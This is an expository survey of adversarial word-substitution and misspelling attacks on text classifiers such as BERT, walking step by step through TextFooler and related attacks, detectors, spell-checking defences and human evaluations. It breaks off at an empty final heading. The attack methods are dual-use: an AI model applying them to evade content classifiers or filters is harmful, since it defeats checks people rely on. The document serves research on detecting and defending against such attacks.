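# Detecting adversarial word substitutions, and how the task differs from detecting misspellings

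## Two ways to fool a text classifier, and what a detector must do

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. An attacker can alter a text slightly so that the classifier picks the wrong category, although a person would still pick the right one. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example. A detector is a procedure that tries to distinguish adversarial examples from clean texts, which no attacker has altered.

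Take a one-line film review: "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." It is negative, and a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018 that developers adapt to particular tasks, labels it negative. Here are two altered versions:

- Skip the **flim** and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd.
- Skip the **films** and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd.

The "films" version comes from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), where the extra letter changed the classifier's answer to positive. The "flim" version is only an illustration, based on a method from *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), which gives the example of changing "heart" to "herat".

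Changing "film" to "films" is a smaller edit than changing it to "flim", since it adds one letter, while swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two edits. But a spell-checker will flag "flim" and accept "films", because "films" is a word. A misspelling attack (many papers say "character-level") inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces characters inside words. A word-substitution attack replaces words with other correctly spelled words, meant to keep the meaning and the grammar.

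Papers on word substitution often argue that it is more important to detect than character changes and harder to tell from legitimate text. For example, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* that spelling and syntax checks easily catch character changes, while synonym swaps get past both automatic checks and human readers. Testing such claims requires some agreement on what an attack must achieve and how to score a detector.

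### What counts as an adversarial example

Write F for the target classifier (the model the attacker tries to fool), x for the original text, y for its correct label and x′ for the altered text. In the definition that Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, use, which follows the same scheme as that of Morris and colleagues, x′ is an adversarial example of x if

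F(x) = y,  F(x′) ≠ y,  and  C₁(x, x′) = … = Cₙ(x, x′) = 1.

So the classifier must label the original correctly and the altered text incorrectly. Each C is a constraint, a yes-or-no test that compares the altered text with the original. Without constraints, replacing the whole review with a different one could count as an attack. Morris and colleagues sort the constraints in use into four kinds: keeping the meaning, keeping the grammar, staying close to the original letter by letter, and non-suspicion, which means that a reader should not suspect the text was altered. Misspelling attacks typically limit the edit distance, the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements. Word-substitution attacks rely more on tests of meaning and grammar.

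The formula does not require y to also be the correct label of x′. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, point out that a language model asked to replace "good" in "the food was good" may well suggest "bad". The result is fluent, but a classifier that changes its answer has made no mistake. This definition relies on the meaning constraint to exclude such cases, while Wang and colleagues' definition explicitly requires the correct label of x′ to equal that of x. This property, called validity, usually holds when the meaning is kept, but not always. Morris and colleagues note that if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Real attacks often fail to meet their stated constraints.

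### Detecting, correcting and hardening

A detector only determines whether someone has altered a text. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) distinguishes it from a corrector, which restores the right label. Their system outputs the corrector's label if the detector flags the text, and the classifier's label otherwise.

Other defences use no detector and instead make the classifier harder to fool. Adversarial training adds attacked texts, correctly labelled, to the training data. Yoo and colleagues note that this usually reduces accuracy on clean text somewhat, and its benefit is disputed. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) reported that it made models more robust, but Morris and colleagues repeated the exercise with five training runs per dataset and found no significant change. The synonym encoding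 of Wang, Jin and colleagues gives each cluster of synonyms a single code before the text reaches the classifier, so a swap within a cluster has no effect. Certified defences prove that no allowed substitution can change the classifier's answer, but they also reduce accuracy on clean text and are hard to scale to large models. A detector runs alongside the classifier and does not change its answers on texts that it does not flag.

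Flagging an adversarial text is enough when the classifier's labels are used only for totals. Yoo and colleagues describe a company that runs a classifier over thousands of reviews to learn what its customers think. An attacker's review is not a customer's opinion, so even a correct label for it would distort the total, and it is better to throw the review away. They call this "discard-rather-than-correct". This works only if honest reviews are plentiful and false alarms do not fall mostly on one kind of reviewer. If the detector tended to flag people with unusual vocabularies, discarding their reviews would introduce a new bias. A spam filter, however, has to do something with each message, so whoever handles the flagged mail must still decide what to do with it.

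### How an attack finds its words

The attacks below are black-box attacks, meaning that the attacker can submit texts and see the label with its confidence score, but cannot look inside the model. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library of the same name, breaks every attack into four parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation that produces candidate changes, and a search method that chooses among them. The standard example is TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, which works as follows.

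1. **Rank the words.** Delete each word in turn and record how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. If a deletion already flips the label, the rise in confidence in the wrong label counts too. Leave out function words such as "the" and "when".
2. **Draw candidates.** For the top-ranked word, take the 50 nearest words in a word embedding, a space in which each word is a list of numbers and similar words lie close together. TextFooler uses a "counter-fitted" embedding, which researchers have adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
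3. **Filter.** Keep only candidates with the same part of speech. Put each one into the sentence and compare the new sentence with the old by means of a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into a list of numbers. Drop the candidate if the similarity is too low.
4. **Test.** If any remaining candidate flips the label, keep the one that leaves the sentence most similar, and stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the confidence most, and go on to the next word in the ranking.

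This procedure cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews averaging 215 words from 90.9% to 13.6%. It changed about 6% of the words, roughly thirteen per review, and needed 1,134 queries to the classifier per review. On single sentences of about 20 words, it cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing three or four words in each.

The other word-substitution attacks change parts of this method. PWWS, introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019), takes its candidates from WordNet, a hand-built database of English synonyms. It can also replace a name with the most frequent name of the same type that does not occur in texts of the correct category. PWWS finds the most damaging synonym for every word before it ranks the words, whereas TextFooler ranks them before trying any replacement. PWWS then orders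 the words by the damage that synonym does, weighted by how much the classifier depends on the original word. Trying every candidate in advance takes many queries. In the benchmark of Yoo and colleagues, PWWS averaged 1,681 queries per film review against BERT, while TextFooler averaged 558.

Synonym lists ignore context. "Poor" and "broke" can be synonyms, but no one calls restaurant service broke. Garg and Ramakrishnan therefore use BERT to generate replacements. Their attack, BAE, hides the word, takes BERT's 50 most likely fillers, and keeps those that have the right part of speech and leave the sentence similar enough to the original. BAE can also insert words, but only its replacement mode is word substitution in the strict sense. In *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), Li, Ma and colleagues instead leave the word in place while BERT predicts replacements. If "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog"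 fits just as well, whereas predictions made with "cat" visible stay closer to it. For sentiment tasks, the attack also removes antonyms, because BERT does not distinguish them from synonyms.

TF-adjusted uses TextFooler's search with stricter constraints, which Morris and colleagues set by asking people which changes preserve meaning. In a review that mentions "some clever bits", TextFooler replaced "bits" with "smithereens", while TF-adjusted replaced it with "traits". Both changes flipped BERT's classification.

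DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack of Gao and colleagues, also starts by ranking words, but is much cruder after that. It makes a random letter edit in each top-ranked word until it reaches its edit limit, without checking along the way whether the label has flipped. This works because many classifiers have a fixed vocabulary and treat every other word as the same "unknown" word. Gao and colleagues estimate that there are about 8 billion seven-letter strings, while a model's vocabulary often holds no more than 50,000 words, so a random edit almost never produces another word in the vocabulary. With up to 30 edits per text, the attack cut a word-based neural network's accuracy on news topics from 90.5% to about 25%. BERT works differently, because it splits rare words into fragments.

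| Attack | Where its candidates come from | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest words in a counter-fitted embedding | sentence 0.84, word 0.5 |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms; similar names | none |
| BAE | BERT's likeliest words with the original hidden | sentence 0.94 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's likeliest words with the original visible | a sentence-similarity filter |
| TF-adjusted | as TextFooler | sentence 0.98, word 0.9, plus a grammar checker |
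| DeepWordBug | random letter edits | none; at most 30 edits in the main experiments |

For the four attacks in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, the table uses the settings they list, which differ in places from the original papers. TextFooler's word threshold, for example, is 0.7 in the original paper. The 0.84 adjusts for an omission in Jin and colleagues' code, which measured the angle between two sentences and set a cutoff of 0.5 but left out a division by π. A comment in TextAttack's code gives the correction, 1 − 0.5/π ≈ 0.84, so the two figures are the same cutoff on different scales. The same arithmetic turns the 0.8 that Garg and Ramakrishnan state for BAE into 0.94, which is probably where the table's figure comes from. TF-adjusted's 0.98 is on another scale because Morris and colleagues used a different sentence encoder.

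The values 0.84, 0.94 and 0.98 are therefore not directly comparable. TextAttack's version of TextFooler also compares only a window of 15 words, and skips the comparison for shorter texts. TF-adjusted is still a much stricter attack than TextFooler. Across five datasets, TextFooler succeeded against BERT in at least 85% of attempts, and TF-adjusted in fewer than 15%.

### The benchmark of Yoo and colleagues

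Generating 5,000 examples on long film reviews with TF-adjusted took up to 44 hours, so it is awkward to rerun such slow attacks for every new detector. Yoo and colleagues therefore published a ready-made collection, built with TextAttack, that combines four attacks (TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adjusted) with four datasets and four classifiers. The datasets are IMDB film reviews (median length 161 words), Yelp restaurant reviews (152), AG-News items in four topics (44) and SST-2 single sentences from film reviews (16). The classifiers are two older neural networks, a word-based CNN and an LSTM, along with BERT and its close relative RoBERTa.

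The authors' own detector experiments use only two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. They cover 30 of the 32 possible combinations of dataset, attack and classifier, because TF-adjusted produced only about 80 successful attacks on SST-2, too few to test on. The collection contains no misspelling attack, though the authors ran a separate trial on one.

Earlier studies rarely explained how they mixed clean and attacked texts, and Yoo and colleagues offer two ways. In Scenario 1, the clean texts and the texts to be attacked come from separate parts of the test set, in roughly equal numbers. In Scenario 2, the same texts are used for both, so an original and its attacked version can both appear, and the proportions depend on how often the attack succeeds. For TF-adjusted on IMDB, there is about one attacked text for every nine clean ones. In both scenarios, the clean texts include some that the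 classifier gets wrong even without an attack. In the main experiments, the attacked texts include only successful attacks.

That last choice filters the examples from some attacks far more than those from others. On IMDB with BERT, TextFooler succeeded 99% of the time, so its attacked texts are nearly a representative sample of the reviews that BERT classifies correctly. TF-adjusted succeeded 11% of the time, so its examples come from the few reviews where a very small change was enough to fool BERT. BERT quite possibly had low confidence in its original predictions for those reviews.

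### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each text a suspicion score and flag everything above a threshold. Suppose a test set holds 100 attacked and 100 clean reviews, and the detector flags 80 of the attacked ones and 10 of the clean ones. The true positive rate is the share of attacked texts that are flagged, 80/100 or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of clean texts that are flagged, 10/100 or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that were attacked, 80/90 or about 89%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, about 0.84.

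Yoo and colleagues describe the true positive rate as the share of flagged texts that are adversarial, which is precision. Their numbers, however, follow the standard definition, the share of adversarial texts that are flagged. If half the texts are adversarial and the false positive rate is 10%, a true positive rate of 96.6% gives an F1 score of 93.5%. They report both figures for their detector on IMDB reviews attacked with TextFooler.

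The distinction matters when attacks are rare. If 900 clean reviews are mixed with the 100 attacked ones, the same detector still catches 80 attacks but also flags 90 clean reviews. Precision drops to 47% and F1 to 0.59, while the true and false positive rates stay the same. Yoo and colleagues fix the false positive rate at 10% throughout, but they say that the right level depends on the application and that the field should lower it. At 10%, a service that discards flagged reviews would lose one in ten clean reviews.

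The AUC does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a random attacked text a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If three attacked texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the attacked text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.89. Because the AUC covers every threshold, it can rank detectors differently from the true positive rate at the one threshold a service would use. In five of the 30 combinations, a rival detector had a higher true positive rate than Yoo and colleagues' detector, but in four of those five, Yoo and colleagues' detector had the higher AUC.

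## How misspellings are detected, and where spell-checking fails

A program can detect a misspelling such as "flim" by checking the altered text against a list of English words. It doesn't need the original review or the target classifier. Such lists already exist, so nobody has to collect attacked texts to build the detector, and the same list works whichever classifier the attacker targets.

### Looking words up

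The altered review reads "Skip the flim and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." A dictionary test splits it at the spaces and looks up each of the ten words. It flags "flim", the one word the attacker changed, because it is missing from the list. It may also flag "philip" and "cd" if the list has them only as "Philip" and "CD".

A spelling corrector also proposes a replacement. The simplest kind picks the listed word that is the fewest letter edits away. This fails when "flim" is a misspelling of "film", because "slim" and "flip" are one edit away and "film" is two. A context-aware corrector also considers how well each candidate fits the surrounding words, so it should easily choose "film" next to "soundtrack". Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, compared two free correctors and found that After the Deadline, which uses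 context, performed much better than Hunspell, a checker common in Linux programs.

The choice of replacement hardly matters for detection, since correcting a word to either "slim" or "film" flags it as wrong. But most experiments measure correction, by running a corrector before the classifier and checking how much accuracy recovers. Gao and colleagues did this with a simple Python autocorrector and a news classifier whose accuracy DeepWordBug had cut from 88% to between 12% and 15%. The autocorrector brought accuracy back to 82% when the attack inserted a letter into each chosen word, 77% when it swapped two letters, 75% when it replaced one and 62% when it deleted one. When the attack deleted two letters per word, accuracy recovered only to 34%, not far from guessing among four topics. These figures probably understate what a detector could do, because a long word with two letters missing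 is usually not a word, so a dictionary look-up would flag it even where no corrector could guess the original.

### A network that guesses the intended word

Pruthi and colleagues put a neural network in front of the classifier to predict which word the writer meant. The network builds on a 2017 design by Sakaguchi and colleagues, who drew on reading studies in which people could read words with jumbled inner letters as long as the first and last letters stayed in place.

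The network receives each word as a first letter, a last letter, and a count of the letters in between, without their order. "Film" and "flim" both become f, m, and one each of i and l, so their inputs are identical. "Trial" and "trail" also share an input, so the network processes the whole sentence, in both directions, before it picks the most likely word for each position from a vocabulary of 10,000. The researchers trained it on film reviews in which they had swapped, dropped, added or mistyped a letter in each word, with the original words as the right answers.

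If the intended word is not among the 10,000, the network usually outputs "unknown". Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling this. The system can keep the word as typed, replace it with "a", a neutral word about equally common in positive and negative reviews, or pass it to a second network, whose vocabulary of 78,470 words comes from a larger collection of reviews.

Their attacker tries every allowed edit until the classifier's prediction changes. It can change only the inner letters of words that have at least four letters and are not function words. After one edit, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8%, while a word-based network's fell from 79.2% to 58.6%. BERT did worse even though it can still use the intact fragments of a misspelled word. The word-based network treats nearly all misspellings of "beautiful" alike, but BERT receives different fragments for each one, so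 the attacker has more distinct inputs to try.

| Defence for BERT | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Network, unknown words passed on | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Network, second network for unknown words | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Network, "a" for unknown words | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

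The version with the second network guessed words best, making 6.9 errors per 100 words, compared with 10.6 for the version that replaces unknown words with "a". But the version with "a" protected BERT better. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to its lower sensitivity, which is the number of different outputs an attacker can produce as a share of the edits tried. Sensitivity was 11% with "a", 15% with the second network and 30% when unknown words passed through unchanged. When the attack only swapped letters, accuracy with "a" stayed at 88.3%, because swapping inner letters does not change what the network receives.

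This system is a corrector. It could be used as a detector by flagging every text it changes, but then any wrong guess on a clean text would cause a false alarm. There would be many false alarms, because about one word in twenty in the test reviews did not occur in the training reviews.

### Spelling defences since then

The good results of 2019 depended on limits on what the attacker could change. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) found that word recognition protects a classifier only if the attacker must keep each word's first and last letters and may not change the same word twice. Without those limits, the paper's own attack succeeded every time. The paper describes adversarial training as more promising, although it hardly helped BERT in the table above. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes several versions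 of adversarial training, including one that perturbs the model's input during training without adding any misspelled texts.

Typos can still reduce the accuracy of large language models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took questions from four reasoning tests and replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key in one word out of ten. They chose the words at random, not to do damage as an attacker would. The average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8% to 81.5%, and with its reasoning mode switched on it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%.

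The same researchers built a detector that uses only the misspelled text. It checks for words that are rare or unlisted, words that a small language model rates as improbable, and words that split into unusually many fragments for their length, then flags a word by majority vote. On words with swapped letters, its word-level F1 score was 0.77 to 0.81. The system was worse at repair. It restored the original word 67% to 70% of the time, and the question-answering models did not become significantly more accurate in any of eight combinations of model and test. When the researchers supplied the correct words themselves, accuracy recovered fully.

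An ordinary spell-checker did no better overall. On a test of yes-or-no questions, it recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to mistyped keys, but it lowered accuracy further when letters were swapped, because it changed the misspellings into the wrong real words. Any later check would then miss the error, which a misspelling like "porblem" would have revealed.

### Hard cases

Attackers and careless typists can also produce real words. *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "Old-form moviemaking at its best", where inserting one letter makes "beast" and swapping two makes "bets". Gao and colleagues consider such collisions very rare, but their estimate is for seven-letter strings. Short words have many neighbours. Replacing one letter turns "best" into "rest", "test", "nest", "pest",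 "belt" or "bent". A dictionary test accepts all of these, so for this test they count as word substitutions, however the attacker produced them. A context-aware corrector may still catch "at its bets", since "best" is close in spelling and fits much better.

Typos in numbers are harder to detect, because context seldom shows which number was intended. If a typo turns 48 into 84, the result is still a valid number, and the right one can't be looked up in a dictionary. On the arithmetic problems that Zhu and colleagues used, models that had first answered correctly gave a wrong answer 77% of the time when a swap affected a number, and 33% of the time when it didn't.

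Spell-checkers can flag correctly spelled names as errors, because no word list contains every surname, product and place. Pruthi and colleagues applied their network to a different task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The version that replaces unrecognized words with "a" lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84%, because it replaced correctly spelled names.

Slang and dialect raise the same difficulty. A standard English word list will flag "finna" or "dinnae", but adding such words to the list gives attackers more words they can use without being flagged. Learners' errors, by contrast, are real misspellings. A dictionary test can find them, but it can't tell an accidental "recieve" from a deliberate one.

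Look-alike characters, by contrast, are easy to catch with a dictionary. The attack in *TextBugger* (2018) changes "foolish" to "fo0lish" with a zero, and "awfully" to "awfu1ly" with the digit one. Readers in the paper's user study mostly noticed the zeros but seldom the ones. A program compares character codes, not shapes, so both words fail the look-up. So would "foolish" with a Cyrillic "о", which looks the same as the Latin letter in most typefaces. A checker will miss the words with digits if it skips all such words, as many do by default to avoid flagging product codes.

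The method hardly works for Chinese. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, and people type it by choosing whole characters from a menu, so a typing error normally produces another real character. Nearly every error is therefore of the "bets" kind. Researchers have built separate correctors for Chinese. *LMSpell* (2025), a paper on spelling correction with language models, cites several, including one that uses the shapes of characters and their spelling in Pinyin, the standard romanisation.

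Even in ordinary English, honest errors are common enough to matter. In the texts that *TextBugger* showed to human readers, half of them attacked and half clean, 34.5% of all errors were there before the attack. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest how many false alarms a spell-checker can raise. They used a spelling corrector to find attacked words in film reviews, and it caught 81% to 94% of those with a letter inserted, deleted or swapped. About half of the words it flagged in single sentences had been attacked, but in full reviews, which averaged 262 words, only about 4% had.

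The paper's examples change one word per text. If all its attacks do, the corrector flagged about 8% of the untouched words in a full review, and a rule that rejects any review with a flagged word would reject nearly every review. A service would have to set a limit on the number of flagged words instead. DeepWordBug, which makes up to 30 edits, would often exceed that limit, but an attack that needs only one well-chosen typo would not stand out from unaltered reviews.

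### The same checker on a substituted word

Replacing "film" with a synonym gives "Skip the movie and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." The dictionary test doesn't flag "movie", because the word is on its list. It may still flag "philip" and "cd", but it would also flag them in the original. The context-aware corrector finds no similarly spelled word that would fit better.

A substitution can read badly and still pass a spell-checker. Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, show an attack that changes "the worst trash I have ever seen" to "the tough trash I have ever seen". Most readers would stumble over "tough", but "worst" is four letter replacements away, which gives a spelling corrector no basis for proposing it.

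Mosca and colleagues state that spell-checkers cannot detect adversarial word substitutions. They cite Wang, Jin and colleagues, who argue only from what synonym substitution is designed to do.

The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that spell-checking is "effective on character-level modifications and partly useful on word-level attacks". It cites two experiments, one by Gao and colleagues and one in *TextBugger*. Gao and colleagues' attack, DeepWordBug, only edits letters, so the claim about word-level attacks must come from *TextBugger*, whose attack either edits a word's letters in one of four ways or replaces the word with a similar one. The survey also says that the network of Pruthi and colleagues detects word-level attacks, but their experiments contain only letter edits.

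*TextBugger* tested a context-aware spell-checking service from Microsoft on attacked film reviews and toxic comments. The service corrected fewer than 10% of the word replacements, a lower share than for any other kind of change. Some of those corrections may not involve real substitutions, because the attack takes its replacements from a word embedding that also contains odd forms. In one published example, it replaces "hell" with "helled".

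Spell-checking did weaken the attack as a whole, since most of its changes were letter edits. Against Perspective, Google's service for scoring toxic comments, spell-checking cut the attack's success rate from 60.1% to 35.6%, and DeepWordBug's from 33.5% to 16.5%. The paper points out that an attacker who expects a spell-checker can use more word replacements.

Zhou and colleagues measured the flagging of words directly, and their results agree with this. Their corrector caught at least 81% of the misspelled words, but it flagged only 17% to 18% of the words that the attack had replaced at random and 14% to 16% of those it had replaced with a near neighbour in a word embedding. Even these flags may have had little to do with the substitutions, because the corrector apparently also flagged about 8% of the words in full, unaltered reviews.

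## Meaning, grammar and suspicion: what the attacks promise and what readers find

A word-substitution attack is supposed to produce text that passes a spell-checker, meets the constraints on meaning, grammar and suspicion, and keeps its correct label.

### Four different conditions

A text can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning. Replacing "compare" with "compares" breaks the grammar, though the meaning stays clear. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" preserves the meaning and the grammar, but it may make a reader suspicious because it mixes the modern "gonna" with the archaic "thee."

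TextFooler's changes to real film reviews fail in the same ways. It turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which means something else. "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick", which is ungrammatical. "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical and fairly close in meaning, but hardly anyone would write it.

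Validity can fail even when the meaning survives, as in the earlier case of "why" and "wherefore", but it can also hold when the meaning changes. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) includes a review in which TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", making the film one of the neatest the reviewer had ever seen. Readers still gave the review the most negative rating possible, presumably because the rest was scathing.

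How much each condition matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone submitting a plagiarised paper needs correct grammar. Someone sharing an illegal copy of a document may not need to avoid suspicion, because the readers know about the changes and don't mind them. What looks suspicious also depends on the kind of document, since wording that looks normal in a small child's homework can look odd in an academic paper.

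### How programs judge meaning

An attack tries far too many words to ask a person about each one, so it uses similarity between embeddings as a substitute for human judgement. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle θ between two lists of numbers, u and v, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Some attacks limit the distance between the two instead. If both lists have length 1, as is typical for counter-fitted embeddings, the two tests are equivalent, because

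‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ.

A minimum cosine of 0.5 therefore allows a distance of up to 1, and a minimum of 0.9 allows about 0.45.

Words that are close together are not necessarily synonyms, however. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, used three methods to draw 30 candidate replacements for each word that TextFooler had changed in news items. They looked the candidates up in WordNet. The table gives the average number of each kind of candidate among the 30.

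| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the same word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embedding | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Fewer than 1% of the embedding's candidates were synonyms in the right sense. In a headline about a private rocket team, its candidates for "team" included "squad", but also "appliance", "chore" and "computer". When "team" was hidden, BERT's suggestions included "helicopter" and "google". TextFooler changed "its manned rocket" to "its desolate bomb" in the same news item.

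These counts somewhat understate how many replacements are good, because Chiang and Lee treat a word as very unlikely to be a good replacement if WordNet doesn't list it as a synonym. BERT also offered "announces" for "sets", for example. The two words aren't synonyms, but "Second Private Team Announces Launch Date" is a good headline.

Taking candidates from WordNet itself doesn't solve the problem, because PWWS ignores the sense in which the writer used a word. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, so "commend" fits. WordNet also lists "urge", but for a different sense of "recommend". Of the 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in 4,140 news items, Chiang and Lee classed 20% as synonyms in the right sense and 75% as synonyms in the wrong one. In one item, about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood, PWWS replaced "blood" with "lineage". Chiang and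 Lee used a program to predict the sense of each original word, and its mistakes will have led them to class some good replacements as bad.

Filtering by word similarity removes some kinds of poor candidates much better than others. Chiang and Lee tested how well it separates synonyms in the right sense from other words, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would score 0.5. The score was 0.980 against antonyms and at least 0.90 against random words, but only 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense. Against other forms of the same word it was 0.433, worse than guessing, because "recommends" is usually closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is. Raising the similarity threshold therefore favours changes of word ending.

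Sentence encoders didn't even filter out antonyms. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in a text, antonyms lowered the sentence similarity about as much as synonyms did. Random common words mostly left the similarity above 0.80, and attacks often use a threshold of about 0.85 or lower. This is probably because developers seldom train these encoders to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words.

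BAE relies on the sentence encoder to remove antonyms, but the encoder misses some. In an example from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, BAE changed "this silly film" to "this wonderful film".

Researchers still rely on both measures. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes replacements from the counter-fitted embedding as "previously vetted" synonyms. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) uses sentence similarity to measure how well meaning is preserved, and cites a correlation of about 0.865 between its encoder's scores and human judgements. Even with that correlation, the encoder could still give a high score to a long sentence in which one word has been replaced by its opposite.

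### What readers made of TextFooler

Morris and colleagues put the question to crowdworkers. They tested TextFooler and GeneticAttack, their name for a 2018 attack that evolves a population of altered texts. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and collected ten answers per example.

People tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if one word reverses the meaning. The researchers therefore showed judges the original and altered text side by side and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They required an average of at least 4, but TextFooler scored 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. On average, only about half of the judges chose the most popular answer for a given text.

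For grammar they used LanguageTool, a free rule-based checker. It found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many were errors people rarely make. Across 3,115 altered texts, the number of plural nouns or similar words after "a" or "an", as in "a grates", rose from 20 to 294, and the number of wrong verb forms after words such as "can't" rose from 25 to 328.

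The test of suspicion used single sentences from film reviews, because reading long texts takes too long. Judges saw a mix of original sentences and sentences altered by TextFooler, and labeled each as real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They flagged 57% of the altered sentences and 19% of the originals, so 43% of TextFooler's sentences passed as real.

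### The price of stricter constraints

TF-adjusted, which uses higher similarity thresholds and checks grammar with LanguageTool, produced better texts. Meaning ratings rose from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB reviews and from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp reviews, just below the target of 4. On single sentences, judges could now tell real from altered only 58.8% of the time.

But the stricter attack seldom succeeded. The researchers also removed one constraint at a time to see which had the largest effect.

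| Share of attacks on BERT that succeeded | IMDB reviews | Yelp reviews | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| TF-adjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| TF-adjusted without the grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| TF-adjusted without the sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| TF-adjusted without the word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

Nearly all of the drop in attack success on IMDB depends on the word threshold. Without it, the attack succeeds as often as TextFooler, even with the sentence threshold at 0.98. This fits Chiang and Lee's finding that sentence encoders miss bad replacements. The grammar checker prevents very few attacks.

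A better search doesn't help much either. With the same strict constraints on single sentences, GeneticAttack's search raised the success rate only from 10.6% to 12.0%, while the number of queries per text rose from 27 to about 4,400. Morris and colleagues conclude that BERT is fairly robust to synonym attacks that keep meaning and grammar.

That conclusion depends on what the word threshold removes. If it keeps changed endings more often than true synonyms, as Chiang and Lee's scores suggest, then it discards good substitutions that might have fooled BERT. It also lets through some bad ones. TF-adjusted changed "Chavez Recall Vote" to "Chavez Recall Voted" and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed", and LanguageTool flagged neither. When Chiang and Lee deliberately put about four verbs per news item into the wrong form, LanguageTool reported only about one error per item. So TF-adjusted's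 texts can contain new errors even though LanguageTool counted none. Changed endings can also be grammatical, as when "film" became "films" in the first example of an attack.

### Substitutions chosen by people

A person who knows the language might find good substitutions that a similarity threshold misses. Mozes and colleagues had 43 crowdworkers try to fool a classifier built on RoBERTa by replacing words in 170 IMDB reviews, without adding or deleting any. The screen highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and showed the new confidence score after every change.

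The workers fooled the classifier on 86% of the reviews when they could make any substitution, but on 49% when they had to keep the meaning and the grammar. Researchers with experience in language processing did even worse.

Other people then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews. Only 58% of the workers' successful examples kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler and 82% to 86% for three other attacks. Multiplying that 58% by the workers' success rate shows that they produced a valid adversarial example for only about 28% of the reviews. They may have concentrated on the words that carry the sentiment, since those most affect the classifier's answer. The workers' substitutions that kept the sentiment seemed about as natural as the programs'.

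People's changes increased the number of grammar errors in 35% of the reviews, compared with 57% for TextFooler and 92% for BAE. People also needed fewer queries, about 11 per successful example compared with 515 for TextFooler, although the human figure excludes the queries used to produce the highlighting.

### Nine attacks and 378 readers

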